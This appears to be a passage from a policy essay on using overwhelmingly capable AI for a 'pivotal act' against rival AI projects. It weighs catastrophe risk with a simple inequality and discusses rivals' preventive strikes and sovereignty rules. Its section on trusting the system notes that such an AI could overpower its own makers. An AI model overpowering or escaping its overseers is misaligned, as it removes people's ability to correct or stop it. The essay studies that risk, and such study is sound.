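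General superhuman ability would differ from narrow ability because many tasks have to succeed together. A system trying to keep the whole world free of dangerous AI would have to break into computers, design and build equipment, anticipate how governments would react, and adjust its plan when they reacted unexpectedly. A narrow system that excelled at one of these tasks would need people to do the rest, and their slowness and mistakes would limit the operation. Depending on people is also a safeguard, since they can refuse to continue.

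A coalition of states might therefore get much of what it needs from a few narrow systems. One might pick out suspicious electricity use and another might find flaws in a holdout's software, while officials decided whom to inspect or attack. MIRI's "minimal aligned AGI" of 2017 lay between these tools and full superintelligence. It was meant for a laboratory that expected little help, so the AI had to do much more of the work. A laboratory acting against the wishes of every government would probably need something close to superintelligence, because the AI would have to replace the army and the administration as well as the inspectors.

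### Trusting the system first

An AI that could overpower every holdout could also overpower its makers, who would have to trust it before anyone had shown how to make such systems trustworthy. According to Reed's (2026) notes to an interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks that companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman. Irving also thinks that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

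Yudkowsky's own standard is startlingly low. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept a system that carried out a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people. This makes sense only if the alternative is worse, and a short calculation shows how much depends on that. Let *f* be the chance that the enforcing AI itself causes a catastrophe, *s* the chance that it otherwise ends the danger, and *h* the chance that a holdout causes a catastrophe if nothing ends it. Using the AI reduces the total risk if

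*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)*h* < *h*

Suppose *s* is 80 percent. If *h* is 60 percent, the AI is worth using as long as *f* is below about 55 percent. If chip limits and inspections could lower *h* to 20 percent, *f* would have to be below about 17 percent. If *h* were 95 percent, almost any system with a fair chance of behaving well would be an improvement. Two people who agree about how hard alignment is can therefore disagree about using such a system, because one of them expects ordinary enforcement to fail.

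Nobody can measure *f* with much confidence. Developers can test an AI in a laboratory, but they can't test how it will behave once it is stronger than everyone who might correct it. They might also judge their own system leniently if they believed that a worse competitor was about to finish. A delay would let researchers lower *f* and find out how low it is. Time is therefore nearly as valuable for a plan based on overwhelming capability as for one that avoids it.

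### Followers a few months behind

An AI that far exceeds human ability may still be only slightly better than its competitors. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over countries with today's AI, but not over a rival whose systems are only slightly worse. According to public evidence in 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models are about three to eight months behind the leaders on most general measures. Rivals could also close that gap through theft.

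The opposing view is that a lead of a few months could be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion the leader might have substantially superhuman systems while its rival still had roughly human-level ones. If AI sped up research tenfold, for example, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

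The leader would still have to turn that progress into power over the physical world. If it needed a year to build the necessary machines, a follower seven months behind would have equally capable AI five months before those machines were ready. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, points out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A purely digital attack would avoid most of this delay but leave most of the rival's equipment intact.

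Nuclear weapons make the task harder still. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say that a decisive advantage would require the leader to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. A surprise attack that disabled 99 percent of a country's 600 warheads would leave six. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or make a nearly perfect missile defence. Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

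### Rivals may strike first

A rival might attack without being certain that the leader will succeed. Patell and Guest think a government may attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war, if it believes the United States is about to gain the power to destroy it as an independent state. Such beliefs are hard to correct when they concern AI, because outsiders can't count an AI's abilities the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

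It is unclear how likely this is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the absolute chance of preventive war to be low, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This offers little reassurance about pivotal acts, since destroying other countries' AI projects is an attack to preserve a monopoly. A laboratory might consider it a safety measure, but the countries whose data centres stopped working would have no reason to see it that way.

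The leader could promise to use its power only against dangerous AI and leave other governments alone. Patell and Guest explain why the promise would be hard to believe. A penalty for breaking it that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made immensely richer and stronger. The country's leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once dominance is within reach. Rivals might be easier to reassure if they doubted that dominance was possible or expected it to be temporary.

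Patell and Guest suggest requiring an AI to respect other countries' sovereignty. A strict version of that rule would reassure a rival because the AI would refuse to attack it, but the AI would also refuse to destroy a holdout's data centre abroad without the host government's consent. An exception for dangerous projects would allow enforcement, but whoever decided which projects were dangerous would have the power over other countries that the rule was meant to remove. The United States and China could make that decision jointly, but they would first have to reach much of the agreement that overwhelming capability was meant to make unnecessary.
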